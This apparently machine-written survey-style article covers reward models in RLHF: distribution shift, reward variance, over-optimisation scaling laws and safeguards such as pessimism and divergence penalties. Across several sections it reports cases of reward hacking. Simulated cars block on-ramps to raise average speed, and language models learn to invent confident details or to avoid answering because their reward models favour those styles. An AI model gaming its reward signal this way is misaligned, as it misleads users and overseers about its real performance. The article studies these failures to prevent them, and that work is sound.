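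Without such conditions, stable solutions can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021). They develop ways to directly minimise the loss on the data that results from deploying the model. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier researchers studying policies that change their own environment also aimed only for stable policies, which they reached by repeated retraining.

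Some methods adapt the reward model to the current policy without collecting new feedback. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, but gives more weight to answers that the current policy has become more likely to produce. This improved results in summarisation and chat. Reweighting can't help with kinds of answers that nobody compared.

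In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have the reward model label the policy's new answers itself. A filter removes unclear cases, and the remaining answers count as good if they score above the model's estimate of the average for that prompt, and bad otherwise. Training then pushes the two groups further apart. This raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, and the policy's win rate on a test of difficult prompts from 30.2% to 33.9%. The method can make a mostly correct reward model more consistent, but it has no independent source of correction, so it can also reinforce the model's mistakes.

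### A reward model that suits one policy may not suit another

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by comparing the scores of answers the model produces. If those scores are almost equal, they provide little signal for training, even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure the spread in scores with *reward variance*, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy.

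They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. A perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to learn from, while one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can be fast if it scores one good answer far above the rest. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to answers that one policy often gives and another almost never does. The last two proofs assume that training can adjust the probability of each complete answer separately, which is simpler than training a real language model.

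A perfect ranking would still lead to the best policy if training continued long enough. In practice, training often stops early, partly because an imperfect reward model does more harm the longer the policy trains against it.

The team tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A strong existing reward model supplied the "true" reward in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, some between the policy's own answers and some between answers in a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate model with low variance by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order. They put all scores on a common scale before measuring variance. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

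| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

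Training on the model with squeezed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model could beat training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward of policies trained on learned models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The comparison included only a handful of reward models, and the team had built one of them to be accurate and slow, so the negative figure doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

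A second experiment used four publicly available reward models to train several language models, and no single reward model was best for all of them. One had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) found that even a reward that stays accurate as the policy changes may not help much. Its reward is an estimated probability that an answer is correct. Across 25,600 answers from a policy in training, these probabilities differed from the actual success rate by an average of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge, though neither reward had been adjusted to that policy. But the gain in accuracy only partly carried over to the policy, because in some groups of answers neither reward gave it a usable signal. The reward was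 also easy to check on the policy's own behaviour because the questions had an answer key, and there is no such key for what people value.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that the match between reward model and policy matters. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. The paper compares benchmark scores with performance in two practical uses. In the first, a language model writes 16 answers and the reward model selects one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers.

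The second use was reinforcement learning. The team trained the same language model with 17 different reward models. The language model averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks before this training. The table leaves out three deliberately poor reward models.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Score when selecting from 16 answers | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from the same family as the policy, with matching prompts | 50–69 | 48–54 | 59.5–60.7 |
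| Two from the same family, with different prompts | 66–67 | 49–50 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from a different starting model | 69–73 | 55–56 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were the best at selecting answers, yet they hardly improved the policy. Among the nine matched models, the benchmark score made almost no difference, and the best policy came from one that scored only 56. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own language model instead of using the finished reward model. They didn't establish why the starting model matters so much, but low reward variance is one possible explanation.

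It is also unclear how much feedback should go to the policy's own answers. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows that collecting comparisons closer to what the policy produces can tighten a bound on the error, but it doesn't derive a rule for dividing the budget. Razin and colleagues' figures suggest that a mixture may lose little accuracy. Compared with training only on the policy's answers, training on an even mix of the policy's and the dataset's answers lowered accuracy on the policy's by 2 percentage points and raised accuracy on the dataset's by almost 13.

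## What happens when optimisation moves the policy away from its data

Labelling a policy's current behaviour makes the reward model accurate for that policy, but further training changes the policy, even if the task and the world stay the same. The more the situations it visits differ from those that were labelled, the more inaccurate the reward model can become.

### How error grows with distance

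Let d₀ be the visit distribution of the behaviour that people judged and d₁ the visit distribution of a new policy. Each adds up to one. If e(s, a) is the size of the reward model's error, the average error that the new policy meets is

Σ₍s,a₎ d₁ e = Σ₍s,a₎ d₀ (d₁/d₀) e ≤ C × Σ₍s,a₎ d₀ e,

where C is the largest value of d₁/d₀ anywhere. The new average error is at most C times the old one.

Suppose the reward model is off by 10 in situations that make up 0.1% of the old visits and exactly right everywhere else, so its average error on the old visits is 0.01. If a new policy spends half its time in those situations, C is 0.5/0.001 = 500 and the average error rises to 5, which is as high as the bound allows. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible error in a predicted return rises from 1 to 500.

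One rare situation can make C enormous even if it hardly matters. Suppose the error is 0.01 everywhere, and one situation goes from one visit in a million to one in a thousand. C is then 1,000, so the bound allows an average error of 10, although the actual average is still 0.01. A gentler bound uses the *chi-squared divergence*,

χ² = Σ₍s,a₎ d₁ (d₁/d₀) − 1,

which averages the ratio over the new policy's visits instead of taking its largest value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

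Σ₍s,a₎ d₁ e ≤ √(1 + χ²) × √(Σ₍s,a₎ d₀ e²).

For the rare situation, 1 + χ² is about 2 and the bound is 0.014. In the earlier example, if the policy spreads the other half of its time as before, 1 + χ² is about 250 and the bound is again 5. The disadvantage is that the last factor is a root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight. In that example it is 0.32 on the old visits, while the plain average error is 0.01. Both bounds become infinite if the new policy reaches a situation absent from the old data.

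A small change in a policy's actions can cause a large change in which states it visits. For example, all of the reward model's errors might lie beyond a one-way door. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a policy that goes through the door once in 100,000 steps makes 0.1% of its discounted state visits beyond it. A policy that goes through once in 100 steps makes half of them there, even though the two policies act alike at least 99% of the time before the door. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found the same effect in a simulation of diabetes care. A policy that tended to give slightly less insulin than the original left patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

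Laidlaw and colleagues also turned the chi-squared divergence into a guarantee about true returns. Let ρ be the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the old visits. Measure each gain as the rise in average reward per visit, in standard deviations of that reward on the old visits. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [apparent gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)].

With a correlation of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, an apparent gain of more than 0.44 guarantees a true gain. With a χ² of 249, as in the example, the apparent gain has to exceed 6.9 for the same guarantee. So a reward model's close agreement with people on the old behaviour guarantees very little about a distant policy.

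They tested what happens with no limit on the distance. In five simulated tasks, the reward used for training correlated with the true reward under a sensible starting policy. Designers had written four of these training rewards by hand, and the fifth was a small reward model used in place of a larger one. The table gives the median true return over five runs, in units that differ by task.

| Task | Starting policy | After training without a limit |
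|---|---|---|
| Controlling traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Managing a pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Giving insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Answering prompts | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 |

In the traffic task, the designers rewarded average speed, which is correlated with shorter journey times when people drive normally. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved fast while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so data on human driving did not show that the correlation could fail.

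### Why optimisation finds overestimates

The bounds apply to any new policy, whatever method produced it. Optimisation does more harm than a random change of policy would, because it moves the policy towards high scores, some of which are high only because the reward model is wrong.

Suppose a language model writes n answers to each prompt and the user gets the one that a reward model scores highest, a method called best-of-n. One answer in 1,000 has a feature that makes the reward model overrate it by 10, which is enough to beat any ordinary answer. With one answer per prompt, the user gets an overrated answer 0.1% of the time. With 693 answers per prompt, the user gets one about half the time. If the reward model underrated these answers by 10 instead, the user would almost never get one, and the average error on the chosen answers would fall towards zero as n grows.

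Reinforcement learning has the same effect more gradually. Suppose one small step of training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η r̂), where η is the size of the step, and rescales the results to add up to one. The average of any quantity f then changes by about η × Cov(f, r̂), where the covariance is over the answers the policy currently gives. If u = r̂ − r is the overestimate, then

change in average overestimate ≈ η [Var(u) + Cov(u, r)],

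change in average true reward ≈ η [Var(r) + Cov(u, r)].

If the errors are unrelated to the true reward, both covariances are zero and both averages rise. If the two variances are also equal, half of the rise in score is a rise in true reward. The policy is worse than its score indicates, but it keeps improving.

The true reward falls only if its covariance with the score becomes negative, meaning that the current policy's higher-scoring answers tend to be worse. This can happen when the policy moves outside the range of the comparison data. If longer answers were usually better in those comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length. Training then makes the answers so long that extra length makes them worse, even though their scores keep rising.

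In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) note that overestimates account for most known cases of a system exploiting its reward function, and that correcting a few of these overestimates may be enough to restore good behaviour.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward first rises and then falls as optimisation continues. Human judgements would have been too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the large one. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and scored the results with the large one.

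Let x be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gain in true reward followed

x (α − βx) for best-of-n, and

x (α − β log x) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method of optimisation. The first formula peaks at x = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The second peaks at x = exp(α/β − 1) and reaches zero at 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

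"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes β, the coefficient for how much over-optimisation reduces the true reward, mainly to answers outside the range of the reward model's training data. β shrank smoothly as reward models grew. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. KL divergence wasn't a comparable measure of optimisation across the two methods tested, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n sampling did for a similar gain.

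*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula for this curve also fits methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of more feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

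σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Moving the policy further than about log(pM) therefore can't raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. If p is 0.01, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to a million raises the data's part of the limit only from 3.3σ to 4.5σ.

The experiments tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest learned reward model, the proposed rule, based on √(log M), explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 80.3% for a rule based on √M and 99.0% for one based on log M. The data could therefore barely distinguish the proposed rule from the log M rule. The experiments involved choosing among existing answers or reweighting them, and didn't train a policy.

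Aouad and colleagues assume that whoever picks the comparisons knows nothing about the rewards or about which prompts will come up. Targeted feedback uses such knowledge, so it might do better than their limit. They leave adaptive collection to future work.

### Training a new policy on a frozen reward model

In these experiments, the policy starts near the data and moves away, whereas a new policy trained from scratch on a finished reward model starts far from the data and has to move towards it.

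Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried this with nine video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their usual procedure trained the policy and the reward model together, using up to 6,800 comparisons, mostly from a simulated judge that had access to the game's score. For the test, they froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and used it to train a new policy. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original procedure in any game, even though having a finished reward model from the start should have made learning easier.

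In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, because the new policies found behaviour that the reward model scored highly but that lowered the actual game score. Policies sometimes exploited the reward model while feedback continued too, but this lasted only when feedback had stopped. Until then, bad behaviour that became common soon appeared in the clips, and the judge could mark it down.

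McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) devoted *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* to this test and studied what makes such failures more likely. Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The true reward favours speed and slightly penalises effort. Each run of reward learning used 2,000 comparisons of short clips over 50 rounds, with answers simulated from the true reward.

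They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds, from roughly 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round (1 million to 8 million in total), and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times, froze each resulting reward model, and trained five new policies on it from random starting points, for a total of 50 new policies.

More practice raised the original policy's true return and lowered that of the new policies. The reward models with the most practice looked best when judged in the usual way, by the policy trained alongside them, but they were the worst for training other policies.

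McKinney and colleagues looked for an explanation in the clips. With 8 million steps, the original policy soon ran well, so nearly all the clips showed good running. With 1 million steps, the clips ranged from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model trained on the concentrated data learned to tell good running from slightly better running but learned little about the stages between flailing and running well. The original policy no longer needed that information, but a new policy needs it because it starts by flailing. The researchers didn't test this explanation separately, for example by adding poor clips back into the concentrated data.

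This is the most direct test of the harm targeting does. A policy that improves quickly between rounds concentrates the feedback on good behaviour, even if nobody intended to target it. The new policies in every setting were trained with the same learning algorithm and with reward models built on the same number of answers, so the difference must come from which clips those answers were about. Collecting feedback only on recent behaviour, as Hu and colleagues recommend, should strengthen the effect, though their experiments measured only the policy trained alongside the reward model.

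A second experiment shows what can go wrong in places without data. A grid of 20 by 20 squares has two rooms with a narrow gap between them, and the true reward is for staying in the inside room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the comparisons included little of the outside room. The reward model, a small neural network, scored some outside squares higher than any in the inside room. Across 20 runs, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

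The team then replaced the single network with the average of five, each trained on a different resample of the comparisons. Every new policy did at least as well as the original policy from the same run. The original policies did about the same with one network as with five, so the benefit of averaging didn't show up in their returns. Averaging helps because the networks make different mistakes where they have no data. If five errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.45, so a false peak is less likely to exceed the true rewards.

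The main result did not appear in a simpler task. On a 10 by 10 grid with a reward in one corner, training the original policy for longer didn't lower the new policies' returns, even though the learned rewards began to move away from the true ones after 400,000 steps, as measured by the EPIC distance. McKinney and colleagues suggest that on such a small grid the original policy either finds the best route in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails completely, with no gradual decline in between.

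They also point out that their tasks and reward functions were simple, and that the failures in Atari may have a different cause. More practice lowered the new policies' returns in one task but not in another, so it's too early to say how general the trend is. Results from HalfCheetah, the two rooms and three of the Atari games support the broader finding that a good policy can hide a bad reward model.

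### What current language models show

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent measurements. The team trained small language models against reward models, both drawn from the Qwen and Llama families. They used the average score from two larger reward models as a stand-in for true quality, and separate AI judges agreed with it on about 85% of test pairs. In one run, true quality peaked after 370 of 600 training steps and then stayed level, while the score from the reward model used in training kept rising. Quality fell little or not at all in the main runs. The team attributes this to a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

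The table shows how much of the final gain in score was not matched by a gain in quality. It also shows how the models answered test questions, both ordinary factual ones and ones about studies, laws or companies that don't exist.

| Language model | Reward model | Gain in score without gain in quality | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
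| Qwen | None yet | – | 83% | 10% |
| Llama | None yet | – | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 97% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 30% | 98% |

Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen reward model scored confident details highly, so both language models learned to make them up. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that explained how to look something up, so both language models learned to avoid answering.

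Both reward models also scored answers that agreed with a user's mistake about the same as other answers, although the true quality of these answers was much lower. They did not become more common with training. The covariance rule predicts this, because training makes a behaviour more common when it raises the reward model's score, and agreeing with a mistake had little effect on the score.

Some of the same researchers tested the rule directly in a follow-up, *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They changed how highly a reward model scores headings, lists and closing summaries, and used the rule to forecast the effects before training. In 54 training runs, they correctly predicted the direction of every behaviour change for which they had a consistent forecast.

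They also predicted which edits would most widen the gap between score and quality, and ranked them. Over the first 30 steps, the predicted order closely matched the actual one, with a correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the actual order had reversed. The reversal was correlated with how far the policy had moved, though real improvements to the reward model kept their order. Testing a reward model on the current policy's answers can therefore predict the next few steps reliably but be misleading about the end of training.

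Developers often respond by repeating the whole process, with new comparisons of the latest policy's answers in each round. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for k rounds that each cover a distance of x/k. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gain is

x (α − β log x + β log k).

The extra βx log k grows more slowly with each round. A second round adds 0.69βx, a third 0.41βx and a fourth 0.29βx.

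In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on small language models, treating a larger reward model's scores as the true scores. After one round, policies that moved beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats had true scores below zero. After four rounds, this no longer happened, and the gap between learned and true scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. A small gap remained whatever the team tried, and in every round the learned and true scores began to diverge once the policy had moved far enough.

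Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the latest ones. Much of that advantage came from having more data. With the amount of data held constant, mixing old and new comparisons was only slightly better than using new ones alone.

The results also depended on where each round's policy started, and restarting from the original language model each time was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round could not recover from earlier over-optimisation, and their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Fresh feedback can correct the reward model, but it doesn't automatically undo what the policy has already learned.

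There is also evidence that a policy can change without making a frozen reward model unreliable. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics and science questions, with rewards from a fixed network that estimates whether an answer will be correct. Over 310 steps, the network's ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones showed no significant trend in any of the runs that the paper classes as healthy. But whether a mathematics answer is correct doesn't depend on its style, so the experiment is weaker evidence about rewards for tone, honesty or helpfulness, where a reward model can mistake style for quality.

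### Whether the reward model still matters once the policy works

One reply is that the reward model's errors no longer matter once the policy works, because people use only the policy and its developers can discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this for a policy that only has to work passably in its training environment. They add that this should count as learning a policy from preferences, not as learning a reward function.

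The reply is sound if nobody will train the policy further, its task will stay the same, and somebody has judged its behaviour directly. The last condition is easy to overlook, but the reward model's score can't establish that the policy works, since the score was high in all the cases above. In HalfCheetah, the policies with 8 million steps of practice did run best, so anyone who wanted only a running robot would have been right to keep them and delete the rest.

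The reply does not hold for later training. Developers update language models regularly, and a developer who replaces the underlying model and trains the new one with the old reward model is repeating McKinney and colleagues' experiment. The new model will behave differently during training than the old one did, so the reward model may have to accurately score behaviour that the comparisons left out.

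A stronger optimiser can also make the reward model fail, even without a new policy. Running the same training for longer moves the policy further along Gao and colleagues' curve, and so does choosing the best of 1,000 answers instead of the best of 16. It's less clear whether a larger policy is itself more dangerous. McKinney and colleagues cite work by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which larger policies trained on deliberately flawed reward functions sometimes got higher scores but lower true returns. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both, with almost the same gap between score and true reward. Two sizes are too few to settle the question. Neither model could deliberately manipulate its reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for systems that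 can.

The reply also fails when developers reuse the reward model for something else, such as filtering training data or training a different language model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared AI judges trained on answers from different language models. All of them improved on validation data like their own training data. But when the team used them to train a language model, judges trained on other models' answers did not improve its performance on the final task. In Malik and colleagues' benchmark, reward models built from a different starting model than the policy's also hardly improved the policy.

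A developer who discards a reward model can still train a new one on the same comparisons, and Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that old comparisons remain useful. But retraining can't supply preferences that were never collected. The comparisons from the HalfCheetah runs with 8 million steps are nearly all between good running and slightly better running, so any reward model trained on them will have to extrapolate to the intermediate stages of learning to run.

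## Safeguards that limit or follow the policy's movement

A reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons has to extrapolate somewhere, so designers try to limit the harm from bad extrapolation. They can keep the policy away from behaviour whose reward is uncertain, or keep it close to behaviour that people have judged. They can also collect more feedback before or while the policy changes.

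### Pessimism

According to the regret inequality derived earlier,

regret ≤ Σ₍s,a₎ (d* − d̂)(r − r̂),

where d* and d̂ are the discounted visits of the truly best policy and of the policy the model ranks highest. To guard against overestimates, the designer can replace r̂ with a lower bound ℓ that is never above the true reward, and have the system follow the policy with the highest return under ℓ. Splitting the sum gives

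regret ≤ Σ₍s,a₎ d* (r − ℓ) − Σ₍s,a₎ d̂ (r − ℓ).

Neither visits nor r − ℓ can be negative, so leaving out the second sum can only raise the right-hand side:

regret ≤ Σ₍s,a₎ d* (r − ℓ).

Regret is therefore at most the gap between the true reward and its lower bound where the best policy goes, regardless of where the chosen policy goes. Feedback only has to make the bound tight along the best policy's path, and the bound can be arbitrarily low elsewhere.

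Suppose the wall on the robot's grid is gone. The robot knows the reward for each food except the pear, which it knows only to be worth between −10 and 10. The pear-and-apple route then has a lower bound of −10 + 3 = −7, so the robot stays with the cherry and the apple. If the pear is worth −10, the robot's regret is 0. If the pear is worth 10, the best route returns 13 and the regret is 9, within the bound of 10 − (−10) = 20.

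The derivation also works with any other policy in place of the best one. A pessimistic system does almost as well as any policy whose route the feedback covers closely, and the designer doesn't need to know in advance which policy that is.

No method can make up for feedback that misses the best option. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) shows this with three options and data about only the first, which is worth 0. In one possible world, the second option is worth 1 and the third is worth 0, and in another the values are swapped. The data are the same in both worlds, so any rule for choosing has a regret of at least one half in at least one of them.

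### Why comparisons need a reference policy

Comparisons leave a constant in the reward function undetermined, so there is no limit to how bad any route's worst case could be. The robot therefore can't use pessimism alone, which compares only worst cases, to choose a route.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with two answers that share one feature and differ in another. Comparing them provides information about the second feature's weight but none about the first's. The comparison therefore reduces uncertainty about the difference between the answers' scores but leaves each score completely uncertain.

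The remedy is to judge each policy by its worst-case advantage over a fixed reference policy. If R is the set of reward functions consistent with the feedback, the system picks the policy π that maximises

min over r in R of [J(π; r) − J(reference; r)],

where J(π; r) is the return of π under r. Suppose comparisons show that the apple is better than the corn by 0.5 to 1.5, and that the pear could be anywhere from 12 worse than the cherry to 8 better. With the cherry-and-corn route as the reference, the cherry-and-apple route is better by at least 0.5. The pear-and-apple route could be worse by 12 − 0.5 = 11.5, so the robot takes the cherry and the apple.

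Zhu and colleagues prove that when rewards are a weighted sum of d known features, the regret of a pessimistic policy after n comparisons shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). The constant depends on how well the comparisons cover the difference between the best policy and the reference. They also construct a four-action problem in which a policy that follows the ordinary estimate has an average regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic policy's regret in that problem shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

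Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the guarantee to more general reward functions, including neural networks, as long as the true reward function is among the candidates. They measure coverage by asking how wrong a candidate can be about a target policy's advantage over the reference if it is nearly right about the recorded comparisons:

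C = max over r of (average error in the target's advantage) / (root-mean-square error on the compared pairs).

The learned policy's return falls short of the target's by at most an amount proportional to Cκ/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. If the target is the reference policy, C is zero, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the reference. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using one of the policies that produced the comparisons as the reference.

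The factor κ reflects how little can be learned from a choice when one option is far better than the other. If returns can differ by 10 under the Bradley–Terry formula, κ is about 22,000. The number of comparisons the guarantee requires grows with κ², so with this range of returns the guarantee is far too weak to use for planning.

Coverage is also harder to achieve when people compare whole sequences of actions. Suppose the best policy takes 20 specific actions in a row, and the recorded behaviour matches it half the time at each step. Every step is well covered, but the full sequence appears about once in a million attempts. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering the individual steps is not enough in general, even if the true reward is a sum over steps.

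Designers can seldom apply pessimism exactly, because finding the policy with the best worst case is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues describe an approximation that turns the constraint on r into a penalty. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) uses their coverage measure, including the reference policy, in work on training language models from preferences. For neural networks, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty for leaving the original policy can replace an explicit lower bound.

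### Staying close to the judged behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues derive such a penalty from their bound on the true gain, described in the previous section. The system maximises

average learned reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ √(1 − ρ²),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the new and old visit distributions, and σ is the standard deviation of the learned reward on the old visits. The correlation ρ between learned and true rewards sets the strength of the penalty. At a correlation of 0.9, λ is 0.44σ, and at 0.5 it is 0.87σ.

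The starting policy has no apparent gain and no divergence, so its guaranteed gain is zero. The policy that maximises the objective has a guaranteed gain of at least zero, so its true return can't be lower than the starting policy's, though it may be no higher. This guarantee holds only if the designer knows the correlation, or at least doesn't overestimate it.

The usual penalty in RLHF is the KL divergence between the new and old policies' action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often the two policies visit each situation, and they prove that almost none of the penalties based only on action probabilities can guarantee a gain in true return. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence. If a situation becomes 1,000 times more common, it contributes about 1,000 per visit to the chi-squared divergence but only about 7 per visit to KL.

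The table shows median true returns over five runs, for the same five tasks and in the same units as the previous section. A chatbot that gives one answer per prompt visits nothing beyond its own answers, so penalising its visits is equivalent to penalising its actions.

| Task | Starting policy | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on visits | Chi-squared on visits | Trained on the true reward |
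|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling traffic | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Managing a pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Giving insulin | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Answering prompts | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

All of these penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without a limit. With the chi-squared penalty on visits, the policy achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task, probably because good pandemic policies differ greatly from the starting one and the penalty discourages useful departures as much as harmful ones.

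Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths for each penalty and reported the one with the best true return. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose a strength that way. The chi-squared penalty on visits makes the choice easier because it worked over a wider range of strengths than the penalties on actions. But in large tasks the system can't calculate the divergence between visit distributions directly, so it has to train a second network to estimate it by telling old visits from new ones.

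### Asking again as the policy moves

A designer who wants the policy to go further can keep collecting feedback as it moves. The classic guarantee for this approach comes from imitation learning, where a system learns to copy an expert. Suppose the system makes a mistake in 0.1% of the situations the expert visits. Its first mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, where it does everything wrong. It would then average about five wrong steps in a 100-step task. In the worst case, the number of wrong steps grows with the square of the task's length.

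In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The system acts, the expert says what they would have done in the situations it reached, and the system retrains on all the answers so far. Let eᵢ(π) be the error rate of policy π in the situations that round i's policy πᵢ reaches. If the training method is good enough at learning from a stream of data, then after N rounds

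(1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ min over π of (1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ(π) + δ,

where δ shrinks towards zero as N grows. An average can't be lower than its smallest term, so at least one of the policies has an error rate this low in the situations it reaches itself. If recovering from a mistake takes at most u steps, the expected number of wrong steps grows with u times the length of the task and no longer with its square. In the example, an error rate of 0.1% and one-step recovery would reduce the five wrong steps to 0.1.

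If people rate behaviour instead of demonstrating it, the same argument yields a reward model that is accurate about the policy it produces. This result is weaker because the system learns from a rating only how good its own action was, not what an expert would have done.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe how a system can get stuck as a result. In their version of the tomato task, a faulty reward function encourages the robot to stand at a sprinkler. One method for correcting the fault compared only the robot's own attempts. The simulated user preferred attempts that watered the three tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler, so the robot learned to value that part of the grid and never explored the tomatoes in the top half.

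For language models, the equivalent is the repeated rounds of RLHF that Wolf and colleagues tested. These rounds narrowed the gap between learned and true scores but didn't close it. Das and colleagues also ask questions in rounds, but their questions don't depend on where the policy moves.

Reweighting old comparisons, as in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, needs no new labels. The method multiplies the training penalty for each comparison by

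[π(a) π(b)] / [π₀(a) π₀(b)],

where a and b are the two answers, π is the current policy and π₀ the original one. A reward model that can't be accurate everywhere then becomes more accurate about the answers the policy gives now. The cost is that a few comparisons can dominate, and the paper's bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight. If the policy is 100 times more likely to give each of two answers than before, their comparison gets a weight of 10,000.

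To prevent this, the team raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 10,000 into about 1.01, and combined old and new probabilities in the denominator. The weights were therefore almost equal, and most of the benefit seems to have come from moving the anchor, the policy from which the KL penalty measures distance, to the latest policy after each stage of training.

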